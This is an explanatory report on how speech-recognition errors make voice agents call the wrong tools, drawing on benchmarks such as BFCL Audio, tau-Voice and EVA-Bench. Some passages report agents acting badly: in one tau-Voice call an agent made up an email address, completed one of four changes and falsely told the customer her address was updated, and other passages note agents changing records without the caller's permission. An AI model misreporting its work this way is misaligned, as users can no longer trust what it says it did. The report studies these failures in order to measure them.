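Removing silence with a speech detector can prevent some transcription errors but cause others. When Mansoor and colleagues ran a common detector before Whisper, the model stopped producing text for silent clips, but its error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With a different detector, the error rate on whispered messages was only 10.7%, but Whisper still produced text for two of the ten silent clips.

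### Another person's words

A plain transcript doesn't show who spoke. Speech-native models can compare the voices but often make little use of the difference. *Still Between Us?* tested five such models on 2,000 artificial recordings in which a second person interrupts. The models were scored as handling the interruption correctly in only 19% to 24% of cases, though the scoring partly reflects the researchers' own view of how an assistant should respond.

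In the same study, the researchers took recordings with two speakers and made versions in which one voice says all the same words. GPT-4o's audio model, which is now old, gave nearly identical answers to both versions. Telling another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, that several people were in the room raised its score from 24% to 37%, mainly because it started ignoring second speakers whether or not they had something useful to say. Training on suitable examples raised the score to 83%, or 60% on real recordings.

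*Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) tested voice commands, including recordings in which a second person also speaks. In one example, the user says "Navigate home" and someone else says "Set temperature to 72". The best system, which combined Whisper with an open language model, chose the right tool for 50.5% of these recordings, compared with 87.9% for short commands from one speaker. The two sets contained different commands, so the second voice may not explain the whole drop.

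### False wake-ups

A wake-word detector has to recognize many pronunciations of a short phrase, even over music or from across a room. Making it stricter causes it to miss more real requests, while making it more lenient causes it to accept more words that sound similar.

The best-known measurements of false activations date from 2020. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows near popular smart speakers and recorded up to 0.95 false activations per hour. In *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?*, Schönherr and colleagues played television, news and other audio to 11 smart speakers and found hundreds of phrases that woke them by mistake, including "election", which could wake Alexa.

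Those rates are too old to apply to current devices. For example, the series of filters Apple describes for Siri is from iOS 17, which came out three years later.

### Who gets misheard more often

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Companies have since replaced those recognizers, and newer tests have had mixed results.

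A foreign accent now seems to add few errors when recognizers transcribe ordinary English sentences. The seven recognizers tested in WildASR had error rates of 2.2% to 6.8% on non-native speakers, close to their 4.1% average on a standard set of clear English recordings. WildASR doesn't test African American English separately, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found has closed.

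Speech recognizers often get names wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the models got 64% of street names right for people whose only main language was English and 46% for people with other main languages. When the researchers looked up one small Whisper model's transcripts on Google Maps, the resulting location was on average 1.26 miles from the right one for the first group and 2.4 miles for the second. Only 10 of the 78 speakers had no English among their main languages, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

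*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found a similar weakness with African-accented English. Average error rates were as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan accents and two or three times higher for West and North African accents. On African names, numbers and spoken financial commands, most models had error rates above 40%.

Recognizers make more errors on children's speech than on adults', even with ordinary sentences. The recognizers tested in WildASR had error rates of 18.2% to 29.4% on English-speaking children and at most 2.9% on speakers over 50, though the recordings came from different collections. Tay and colleagues blame training data dominated by working-age adults who speak standard varieties. They also had a speech synthesizer read the children's sentences in childlike voices. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children, who hesitated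 and spoke less steadily. Tests that rely on synthetic speech, as *Audio2Tool* does, may therefore make recognizers look better than they are.

The gaps are wider in some other languages. *Voice of India* (2026) reports error rates for Bhojpuri and Maithili four to five times higher than for Hindi, even among the best systems. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems on Emirati Arabic, and all had error rates between 48.8% and 61.8%. Some of those errors may come from spelling differences, since Arabic dialects have no standard written form. But 14 of the 20 Emirati clips were hard for every system, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by switching among the eleven.

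*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) surveyed speakers in several American dialect communities. When recognition failed, 82.8% repeated themselves, 26.5% imitated the assistant's way of speaking and 21.9% asked someone else to operate the device. Repetition works well if a passing truck drowned out the word the first time. It is less likely to help if the recognizer has trouble with the speaker's accent, because the accent will be the same the second time.

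## How a wrong word becomes a wrong tool call

A wrong word in the transcript doesn't always change what a voice agent does. The language model may ignore it, work out what the user said, or copy it into a tool call. The software that receives the call may then reject it or carry it out.

| The user says | The transcript reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight to Austin | Book **the** flight to Austin | The agent books the right flight |
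| Book a flight to Austin | Book a **fight** to Austin | The agent works out the right word and books the right flight |
| Move final_report.pdf | Move **final report.pdf** | The computer finds no such file and the call fails |
| Book a flight to Austin | Book a flight to **Boston** | The agent books a flight to the wrong city |
| Close the windows and lock the car | Close the windows **unlock** the car | The agent uses the wrong tool |
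| Don't book the flight | Book the flight | The agent books a flight that nobody wants |

The file name and the flight to Boston are Salesforce's examples, and the other rows are made up. The Boston flight, the unlocked car and the unwanted booking are the dangerous cases because each is a valid tool call, so the software carries it out without an error message.

### Repair from context

An agent can easily repair "Book a fight to Austin" because the request makes little sense, "fight" sounds like "flight", and the agent has a tool for booking flights but not fights. If the transcript instead reads "Book a flight to Boston", the agent has no such clues that the user said "Austin", because people often fly to Boston.

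Repair works best when the user has given the same information twice. In one of Salesforce's recordings, the user asks for Liam Neeson's contact details and then spells out the name. Deepgram's recognizer wrote "Neeeson", with an extra e, but it got the spelled letters right, so a language model could recover the name. Earlier parts of the conversation can also help. If the user has just reserved a hotel in Austin, a flight to Boston for the same night looks suspicious.

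A model that repairs too eagerly can also introduce errors, for example by changing a correctly transcribed but unusual surname to a common one.

### What the receiving software can reject

Each tool's definition lists its arguments, marks the required ones and may restrict their values. A thermostat tool might accept only temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees. It would reject the call if the recognizer turned "22" into "32", but accept it if "22" became "20".

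Such a check catches more mistakes when fewer of the possible values are in use. Suppose a company has a million customers and gives each one a random ten-digit account number. There are ten billion such numbers, so a wrong one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to another customer, and almost every misheard account number will produce an error message. But a misheard street number, like the one in the Oak Street order, is usually another real address. Misheard amounts of money are even harder to catch, because nearly every amount is valid.

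Some codes include a check digit, which helps detect errors. Card companies calculate the last digit of a card number from the other digits, so that changing any single digit makes the number invalid. This method can't catch errors in a spoken amount such as "fifty dollars", which has no check digit.

A failed lookup can also expose an error. Under the scoring rules in *EVA-Bench*, an agent doesn't need to question what it heard before a simple lookup, but it should ask the caller if the lookup fails. This works well for a booking code but less well for a surname, because a misheard surname may belong to another customer, and the lookup will then succeed.

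If the recognizer drops a required value, the software can notice the gap. *Spoken Function Calling* (Peng, Gao et al., 2026) has the model write a marker, NAN, in place of any missing value so that the system can try to fill it. But the software can't tell when the recognizer has dropped an optional value, such as the time in "turn off the heating at ten".

In Salesforce's file example, a transcription error causes a failure that the user can see. The user asked the agent to move `final_report.pdf` to a "temp" folder. The transcript had a space where the underscore should be, and the agent copied the wrong name into its tool call. The call failed because no file had that name. The agent then told the user that it had created the folder but couldn't find the file, and asked where it was. Salesforce counts this as a failure because the agent should have confirmed the file name first, though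 no file went to the wrong place. If a file called `final report.pdf` had also existed, the agent would have moved that one instead and reported success.

Visible failures are also easier for developers to find. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examines a mobile voice assistant's fallbacks, the stock replies it gives when it can't handle a request. One cause was confusion between the German words "Tassen" (cups) and "Tasten" (buttons). If what the assistant mishears matches something it can do, it carries out the misheard request without giving a fallback, so developers who look only at fallbacks will miss the error.

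### Changing one word at a time

Wang and colleagues measured how much different kinds of wrong words matter. Their test, SpeechEvalX, uses 594 spoken English requests, half from BFCL Audio and half from *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), another test of spoken tool use. The correct response is a single tool call for 540 requests and no call for the other 54.

The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. It received either the true transcript of each request or a transcript from one of three speech recognizers.

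| Transcript | Word error rate | Correct responses | Right tool (when a call was needed) | Right arguments (when the tool was right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True transcript | – | 82.3% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% |

Whisper's recognition errors reduced the agent's correct responses from 489 with true transcripts to 445, a drop of about one in eleven. Paraformer's errors reduced them by about one in eight.

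These totals don't show which wrong words caused the failures. A recognizer can get several words wrong in one request, and requests full of names and numbers may be harder to begin with. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues added errors to the true transcripts of 210 of the requests. They made seven versions of each request, each with one error in a different kind of word. They also compared errors of the same type, such as one substitution ("the" to "a") with another ("22" to "32").

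Each request therefore serves as its own control. The tools, the instructions, the rest of the sentence and the correct answer stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the choice of word. When Wang and colleagues dropped this matching, the average loss for important words rose from 17.3 to 20.6 percentage points, so a looser comparison would have exaggerated the effect.

An altered transcript occasionally turns a wrong call into a right one, because the agent also makes mistakes with true transcripts. Wang and colleagues subtract these lucky cases:

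net loss = (calls spoiled − calls fixed) / number of requests

For negation, this gives (58 − 4) / 210, or 25.7 percentage points. They repeated the test with a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Kind of word altered | Calls spoiled | Calls fixed | Net loss (points) | Net loss, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
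| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Word that indicates the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The gap between important and unimportant words is clear, and the order is the same for both models. The order among the most harmful kinds is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for negation (20.0 to 31.9 points) and numbers (16.7 to 27.6 points) overlap considerably.

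Changing a number that the tool needs made only 51 of 210 calls wrong. That is surprisingly few, because an agent that reads "32" can't know that the user said "22", so nearly all the changed calls should have been wrong. If the agent originally got about 82% of these requests right, roughly 120 calls stayed right after the change. Perhaps some requests gave the number twice, or some edits changed how a number was written but not its value. Wang and colleagues don't explain the result. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact percentages, and a 21.9-point loss doesn't mean that an agent will usually make the right call when an amount is misheard.

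The three recognizers also made errors on their own. Actions failed after 20 of the 42 transcripts with an error in a negation, 35 of the 104 with an error in a number and 37 of the 128 with an error in a name. A transcript can contain several errors, so these figures don't prove that a particular word caused a failure. But they suggest that names and numbers cause more failures overall than negations, because recognizers get them wrong more often.

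The kind of word also helps predict failures. Wang and colleagues trained simple statistical models to tell harmful edits from harmless ones, and scored them by how often they rated a random harmful edit as more likely to cause harm than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A model that used only basic facts, such as the size and type of the edit, scored 0.62. Adding measures of how far the meaning had shifted and whether the edit affected an important word raised the score to 0.73. Also adding the kind of word raised it to 0.78. An agent can't use this method during a call because it requires the true transcript, but a developer can use it to decide which recognition errors to fix first.

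Both language models are small and old. A larger one would probably repair more of the obvious transcription errors, but it would have the same trouble with "32", which looks correct. Each request also involves at most one tool call, so the test doesn't cover a mistake that spreads from one call to the next.

The speech is synthetic too, which probably makes recognition easier. In tests of spoken conversation at the AI company Scale, Matthew Siegel and colleagues found that many speech-native models did significantly better on synthetic speech than on recordings of real people. Hesitations in real speech reduced some models' performance by up to 21.5%.

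### Spoken requests compared with typed ones

BFCL Audio consists of typed requests from an older test of tool use, rewritten in a conversational style with fillers such as "um" and read aloud by speech synthesizers. In 2025, Salesforce reported that cascades typically scored 10% to 20% lower on these spoken requests than on the typed originals, largely because they mishandled names and other dictated details.

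The version of BFCL Audio from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 has about 6,200 tasks with added noise, accents and stumbles. Salesforce and its Berkeley partners found that noise made every system worse, and even the best dropped by about 10%. They consider "quiet" mistakes, such as mishearing a name or a number, the worst.

An agent in BFCL Audio may ask a question before it acts, at least in the 2025 design. A language model checks whether the question is about a detail that the recognizer could easily have got wrong, such as the spelling of a name. If so, a simulated user supplies the exact value. The score depends only on the final tool call, so asking doesn't lower it. An agent that loses points has therefore used a wrong word and also failed to check it. This test is easier than a real phone call, where the recognizer could get the answer wrong as well.

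In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses. They took 313 requests from Confetti, a text-based test of tool use in conversations, and had speech synthesizers read them in six voices. They then compared how the same model handled each request as the original text, as audio, and as a transcript from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe.

| Model | Original text | Audio | Recognizer's transcript |
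|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.9% |

In Salesforce's earlier tests, speech-native models lost more accuracy than cascades did. Here the two designs differ by at most 1.5 points, and neither is consistently better.

Qwen3-Omni's accuracy also fell only modestly when Laskar and colleagues added noise from places such as cafés, buses and kitchens.

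The noise in *From Text to Voice* was fairly mild, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with BFCL Audio. Laskar and colleagues tested signal-to-noise ratios (the power of the speech relative to everything else) from 20 decibels down to 5. Even at 5 decibels, the speech has about three times the power of the noise. Their human checkers found that 94.3% of the noisy clips they sampled conveyed the request faithfully, compared with 97.7% of the clean ones.

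The recognizer, Whisper, also made few errors. Its word error rate was 3.4% to 4.9% on the clean recordings, depending on the synthesizer, and 4.2% to 8.2% on the noisy ones. The rate hardly changed between the loudest noise and the quietest. Noise affects a tool call mainly by causing wrong words, so a test in which noise causes few wrong words can't show how much harm it does. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa et al.) tested louder noise, down to a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech, and reports that performance deteriorated significantly.

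The scoring also differs. Laskar and colleagues require numbers to match exactly but score text values by how close they are in meaning to the correct value, so a slightly wrong value can earn partial credit. In BFCL Audio, a missing underscore is enough to fail a task.

Some of BFCL Audio's loss may also come from the rewording rather than the audio. *From Text to Voice* keeps the original wording in its main test. In a separate text-only test, Laskar and colleagues made the requests vaguer, and Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 37.6%. BFCL Audio's rewording isn't meant to be vague, so its effect is probably much smaller, but comparing the spoken requests with the typed originals measures the effects of both rewording and audio.

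The mild result in *From Text to Voice* is good evidence that a current recognizer or speech-native model can handle clear speech with some background noise, but it provides little evidence about how well either would handle someone shouting across a kitchen or calling from beside a busy road.

### Longer requests and other languages

Pahwa and colleagues also compared how an agent based on Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model performed with true transcripts and with Whisper's. Transcription errors did more damage in longer requests.

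| Type of request | Right tool, true transcript | Right tool, Whisper transcript | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short command ("Open the trunk") | 85.6% | 78.1% | 7.5 |
| Several commands in one sentence | 61.3% | 48.1% | 13.2 |
| Command within a long stretch of irrelevant talk | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Command with a correction ("7... wait, make it 8") | 75.2% | 61.8% | 13.4 |

Longer requests give the recognizer more chances to make a mistake, and a request for several actions counts as wrong if any one of the tools is wrong. *Audio2Tool* is less informative about arguments because, even with true transcripts, this agent got the call exactly right for only 10.1% of simple commands such as "Set the temperature to 72". Most of those failures therefore had a cause other than mishearing.

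The language can matter more than the length. Jain and colleagues tested agents in English and six Indian languages, using Whisper for the transcripts. They added no background noise, so Whisper's errors came from the languages and voices alone. In the Indian languages other than Hindi, replacing Whisper's transcripts with correct ones improved the accuracy of the tool-call arguments by at least 24%. In most of these languages, a recognizer built for Indian languages recovered about 40% to 55% of the accuracy lost to Whisper's errors.

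### Which part of the call goes wrong

Wang and colleagues sorted the 216 tool calls that their one-word edits had made wrong. Laskar and colleagues did much the same for cases where a model made the right call from text but not from audio.

| What was wrong | Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument's value | 47.7% | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
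| Missing or invalid arguments | 22.2% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| The choice of tool | 19.4% | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| The decision whether to make a call | 7.9% | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
| Unreadable output | 2.8% | – | – | – |

A wrong value is the most common problem in every column. The agent uses the right tool in the right way but with the wrong detail, as with the flight to Boston or the parcel for number 50.

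Software that checks calls against a tool's definition would catch few of these mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' test, it could reject the 6 unreadable outputs and probably most of the 48 calls with missing or invalid arguments. The other 162 cases, 75% of the total, would pass this check. Not all of them would cause harm, because some values would fail later, as the file name did, and in some cases the agent may have done nothing. Wang and colleagues compared the calls without running them, so the share that would run successfully is unknown.

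Transcript edits chosen by researchers may also understate how often mishearing leads to the wrong tool. Wang and colleagues' agent made 42 fewer correct calls with Whisper's transcripts than with true ones. Based on the percentages they report, it lost about 24 of these in choosing the tool and about 18 in filling in the arguments. Real transcripts can contain several errors, which together may obscure the purpose of a request.

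Not all of the failures reported in *From Text to Voice* come from mishearing. Laskar and colleagues let the models' output vary randomly where the model allowed it, so a model could answer the same request differently on a second try. Qwen3-Omni failed on 329 of the 1,878 spoken versions (about 17.5%) after succeeding with the text, yet its overall accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Partial credit may explain some of the difference. The rest would have to come from spoken requests that succeeded where the typed ones had failed, which suggests that chance helped some spoken requests and hurt others.

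An agent can also make a tool call when it should have answered the user or asked a question. Laskar and colleagues tested this with spoken versions of 300 requests from When2Call, a benchmark for this problem. Qwen3-Omni recognized 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. A model that calls tools as readily as Qwen3-Omni is a poor safeguard against misheard speech, since it is likely to make a call whether or not the words justify one. But calling tools too readily is a different problem from mishearing, and the models might do just as badly with typed requests.

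Wang and colleagues isolated the recognizer's effect on unwanted calls by comparing results with those from true transcripts. Their agent correctly made no call on 48 of the 54 requests that needed none when it had the true transcript, and on 44 to 46 when it had a recognizer's. The recognizers' errors therefore led to a net increase of two to four unwanted calls, too few to give a reliable rate.

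## How much mishearing contributes to failure in whole conversations

A misheard word doesn't always make a call fail, because the agent can ask again and the caller can object. An agent can also hear every word correctly and still forget part of what the caller wanted. The best available evidence suggests that mishearing triggers roughly a quarter to a third of speech-native agents' failures on tasks that text agents can do. That estimate comes from 91 failed calls, all with simulated customers.

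### Voice and text agents on the same tasks

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 customer service tasks from an existing test for text agents. The tasks include returning goods, changing flights and sorting out a phone plan. A language model plays the customer, and a speech synthesizer reads its lines. To pass, the agent must leave the company's database in exactly the right state, so it can fail by making a wrong change or by failing to make a required one.

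GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Speech-native agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51%, respectively, when the customers had clear American voices. Those rates fell to 26%, 35% and 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

Much of the gap between text and voice probably has little to do with hearing. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, but an agent on a live call has to reply within a second or two. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason this way, completed 54% of tasks, only three points more than the best voice agent with clean audio. Sierra, the software company that developed the test, has since reported in *Tau Voice: Benchmarking Real-Time Voice Agents on Real-World Tasks* that a newer xAI agent reached 67% in April 2026, 29 points above the previous best. Sierra credits the agent's ability to reason. The newer agent may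 also hear better, but removing the noise, accents and interruptions had raised the older xAI agent's score by only 13 points.

To see which audio problems mattered most, Ray and colleagues added them separately to the shop tasks.

| Shop tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
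| With interruptions and other turn-taking problems | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents hurt performance the most on average, though they hardly affected Google's agent. The turn-taking problems include customers coughing, murmuring "mm-hmm" or speaking to someone else. An agent may hear these correctly and still respond when it shouldn't. Across all the realistic calls, OpenAI's agent ignored only 10% of remarks meant for another person.

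Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the shop tasks with clean audio in this run but averaged 67.5% over two runs, so it must have scored about 64% in the other. *EVA-Bench* points out that the customers with different accents also had different personas, so accent may not be the only reason for the drop in the accent results.

### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

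Two reviewers labeled the first critical error in each call from two sets of failed calls. The first set covers tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both completed in text but most of the voice agents failed with clean audio. The second set covers tasks that most of the voice agents completed with clean audio but failed with realistic audio.

| First critical error | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
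| Agent made a logical error | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard the customer | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated customer made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| **Total** | **43** | **48** |

Mishearing was the first error in 23% of the failures with clean audio and 33% of those with realistic audio. Both samples are small, so the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

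Ray and colleagues also report that 79% to 90% of the failures "stem from agent behavior" rather than from mistakes by the simulated customer. The agent's share includes every transcription error in the table, so the remaining 10% to 21% is not an upper limit on the failures caused by mishearing.

Mishearing probably accounts for a smaller share of all failures than of these 91, because the reviewers looked only at tasks that text models or most of the voice agents could do. This leaves out many tasks that are too hard for the agents. However, each call got only one label, and the logical errors include failing to ask the customer to spell a name, so some calls labeled as logical errors may also have involved a misheard name.

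In one call from the test, the agent heard the important details correctly but still failed. A customer named Mei Patel wanted to swap a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and correct her address. The agent searched for an invented email address, "pat.doe@example.com", before she had given one. It then interrupted her while she was spelling her name, but still got the name and zip code right and found her account. It made only one of the four changes she needed, and falsely told her it had updated the address on her orders.

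### How a misheard name blocks the rest of the call

In the shop tasks, the agent must find the customer's account by email address, or by name and zip code, before it can do anything else. If it gets one letter of the email address wrong, the search usually finds no account. The agent then can't look up the order, cancel it or change the address, even if it understood those requests.

Ray and colleagues found that this was the main bottleneck in both sets of failures. The agents were instructed to ask customers to spell out names and emails, but often got the letters wrong too. If a customer gives the letters over several turns, the agent also has to put them together correctly. With realistic audio, some agents stopped responding after repeated failures.

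The test counts both a failed search and an order sent to the wrong address as failures, although a failed search normally leaves the customer's records unchanged. The 26 calls in which the agent misheard the customer are therefore not a count of unintended actions, and Ray and colleagues don't report how many of them ended in a wrong change. Mishearing could cause a larger or smaller share of unintended actions than of failed tasks.

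### Cascades and speech-native agents compared

All the agents in Ray and colleagues' test were speech-native, so the test can't show whether cascades do better. In *EVA-Bench*, researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested seven cascades, three speech-native agents and two hybrids, which take in audio directly but use a separate synthesizer to speak. Each system handled 213 simulated calls five times. The callers wanted help with flights, human resources or computer problems, and the calls were full of names, confirmation codes and employee numbers.

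Across the seven cascades, ElevenLabs' Scribe recognizer transcribed almost all of these key values correctly, while the others got between 59% and 78% right. Cascades that transcribed more of these values correctly also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Those that got less than 70% right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the rest.

This correlation doesn't prove that transcription caused the whole difference, because the cascades also used different language models. Two of them used the same recognizer, Deepgram's Nova-3, and transcribed key values about equally well, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of tasks, compared with 46.5% for the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

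With clean audio, neither design had a clear advantage. The best cascade completed 73.6% of tasks and the best speech-native agent 73.9%, while the weakest completed 33.8% and 34.5% respectively. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, tested in both designs, completed 73.6% of tasks with Scribe's transcripts and 67.4% with the audio itself. Direct access to the audio gave the model no visible advantage, but this doesn't show that transcripts are better, because the two versions ran on different platforms and their margins of error overlap.

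Difficult audio affected the speech-native agents less than the cascades. The researchers repeated 90 of the calls with a French-accented caller, with coffee shop noise, and with both. The accent and the noise each reduced the cascades' task completion by an average of 10 points, and the combination reduced it by 19. The speech-native agents lost no significant accuracy with the accent, about 4 points with noise, and no more than 5 on average with both.

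This result may not apply to other accents. The test used only one French-accented voice, and GPT-Realtime-1.5, which performed well with it, lost 11 points with the mix of accents in Ray and colleagues' shop tasks. Cascades also varied widely, and the two most robust lost little accuracy but became slower or clumsier in conversation, much like the speech-native agents.

Speech-native agents also identified callers more often than cascades did, in 88% of calls compared with 77%, but some of the cascades' failures were not caused by misheard words. Several cascades often fell silent after a very short reply such as "Yes, that's correct", and the call timed out. One cascade, combining the recognizer Ink-whisper with Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the caller in 65% of all calls but 86% of the calls that finished properly.

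An AI judge also found at least one policy violation in 78% of calls with speech-native agents and 53% of calls with cascades. Common violations included changing a record without the caller's explicit permission, which is how a misheard request becomes an unintended action. But the comparison favors cascades in two ways. A cascade that stalls early has less opportunity to break a rule. The judge also compared a cascade's behavior with the transcript its language model received, but a speech-native agent's behavior with what the caller meant to say, so mishearing the caller could count against a speech-native agent but not against a cascade's language model.

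Both designs can also make mistakes in their spoken output. GPT-Realtime-1.5 read a ten-digit number aloud as nine digits, and the synthesizer in one cascade left the K out of flight number SK915. The caller may therefore hear a wrong value even when the agent has the right one in its records.

### Access to the audio or a readable transcript

Speech-native agents are resistant to noise and a French accent, which supports the argument that audio contains useful cues missing from transcripts. Their advantage mostly disappears when the speech is clear, consistent with the near tie that Laskar and colleagues found between the two designs.

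Errors are easier to trace in a cascade than in a speech-native model, because a developer can rerun the cascade's language model with a correct transcript, as Wang and colleagues and Pahwa and colleagues did. A speech-native model has no intermediate transcript to correct. A developer can compare its success rates on spoken and text versions of the same request over many runs, but can't easily tell whether a particular mistake came from mishearing or reasoning. For this reason, *EVA-Bench* could measure the transcription of key values only in cascades. In Ray and colleagues' review, the transcription label is a judgment about what the agent seems to have heard.

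For a company whose customers often call from noisy places, the evidence slightly favors a speech-native agent. If speech is usually clear and a wrong account number would be expensive, a cascade with a very good recognizer seems about as accurate, and its mistakes are easier to investigate.

### Newer speech-native models

More recent models still mishear a substantial share of the details they need. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five speech-native agents in the summer of 2026. In five settings, callers asked for help with banking, insurance, travel, healthcare or deliveries. In a sixth, the agent guided a pedestrian through a city. The best agent, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49.0% of the tasks across all six settings. The same model scored 67% on Ray and colleagues' tasks, so the lower score probably reflects a harder test.

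The agents misheard about one in six of the credentials callers gave to prove their identity. The table shows the results for the five customer service settings.

| Agent | Credentials misheard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 10.4% | 48.0% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 14.4% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 15.5% | 37.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 33.3% | 1.3% |

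GPT-Realtime-2.1 heard credentials most accurately but completed no more tasks than Grok. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic misheard the most, but its main problem was inactivity. It made no tool calls in 53% of its conversations.

These figures allow a rough check on the earlier estimate. If each call involved one credential and every misheard credential caused the task to fail, mishearing would explain about 20% of GPT-Realtime-2.1's failures (10.4 out of 52.0) and 28% of Grok's. The real shares could be lower, because an agent can ask again, or higher, because it can also mishear a date or an amount. But these estimates are close to what Ray and colleagues' reviewers found in older models.

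The scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulated calls. Bhosale and colleagues tested GPT-Realtime-2.1 with three different language models playing the caller, and its success rate ranged from 26.7% to 57.8%. Problems caused by an unsuitable speech detection setting can also be mistaken for failures of the agent. At the default setting, the detector never picked up one of the synthetic voices in 27 sessions, and in 67 of 128 simulations the agent greeted the caller and then fell silent. A more sensitive setting largely solved the problem.

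### Testing whether the audio caused a failure

An agent that fails in a noisy call might also have failed in a quiet one. Ivry and colleagues propose a method called TRACE to separate failures caused by the sound from those that would have happened anyway. A tester copies a recorded request and makes one change to the sound of the copy. The same agent then handles both versions, in a new conversation each time, with the same settings and the same rules for how the simulated user replies. The difference between the results is an estimate of that change's effect.

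Ivry and colleagues illustrate the method with ten imaginary recordings of a request to send a package to 15 Oak Street. In the altered copies, silence replaces the word "fifteen". The agent is supposed to ask for the missing number and then place the order.

| Hypothetical result | Original recordings | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order in the end | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agent broke a rule | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
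| Correct order with no rule broken | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average extra turns for the user | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the original recordings, the agent handles nine requests without trouble. On the tenth, it orders a delivery to the wrong address, then cancels and replaces the order when the user objects. The mistaken order still counts as a violation, so the conversation isn't a success. If testers checked only the final order, they would give the agent a perfect score.

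When the number is removed, the agent asks for it in eight of the ten conversations. Six of those users answer and get the right order, and two give up. In the other two conversations, the agent guesses 15 without asking. The guess happens to be right, but it also counts as a violation.

The agent fails four times with the altered recordings and once with the originals. The missing number therefore accounts for a net increase of three failures, which lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points. A tester who used only the altered recordings would blame the audio for all four failures.

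Testers should also record what kind of rule the agent broke, because in the example violations rise from one to two when the number is missing, while wrong orders fall from one to none.

Replacing a word with silence tests whether an agent notices missing information, but testing whether it confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" would require noise that leaves part of the number audible. The users' replies in this example also have no added noise, so the test could overestimate how well the agent recovers when noise continues.

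Testers need to run each version several times, because an agent can succeed on a request in one run and fail on it in another. *EVA-Bench* found that differences between repeated runs of the same scenario explained more than half of the variation in scores that didn't depend on an AI judge. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* guide recommends adding one source of difficulty at a time, starting with single requests in synthetic speech and then moving on to saved recordings.

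### Measuring safety across a conversation

Task completion doesn't show how an agent reached the result. In some of Bhosale and colleagues' scenarios, the right response is to refuse a request and leave the records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can still end with correct records. Nova 2 Sonic left the records correct in 34% to 42% of calls in four of the settings, even though it rarely did the work required.

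A more direct measure of safety would be the share of an agent's irreversible actions that the user confirmed beforehand. If an agent sends 50 payments, 45 of them confirmed, it scores 90%, even if the other five were correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) used a related score called Irreversible Action Safety. The paper also scored whether the agent got critical details right, asked for confirmation when it needed to, and still achieved the user's goal after a recognition error.

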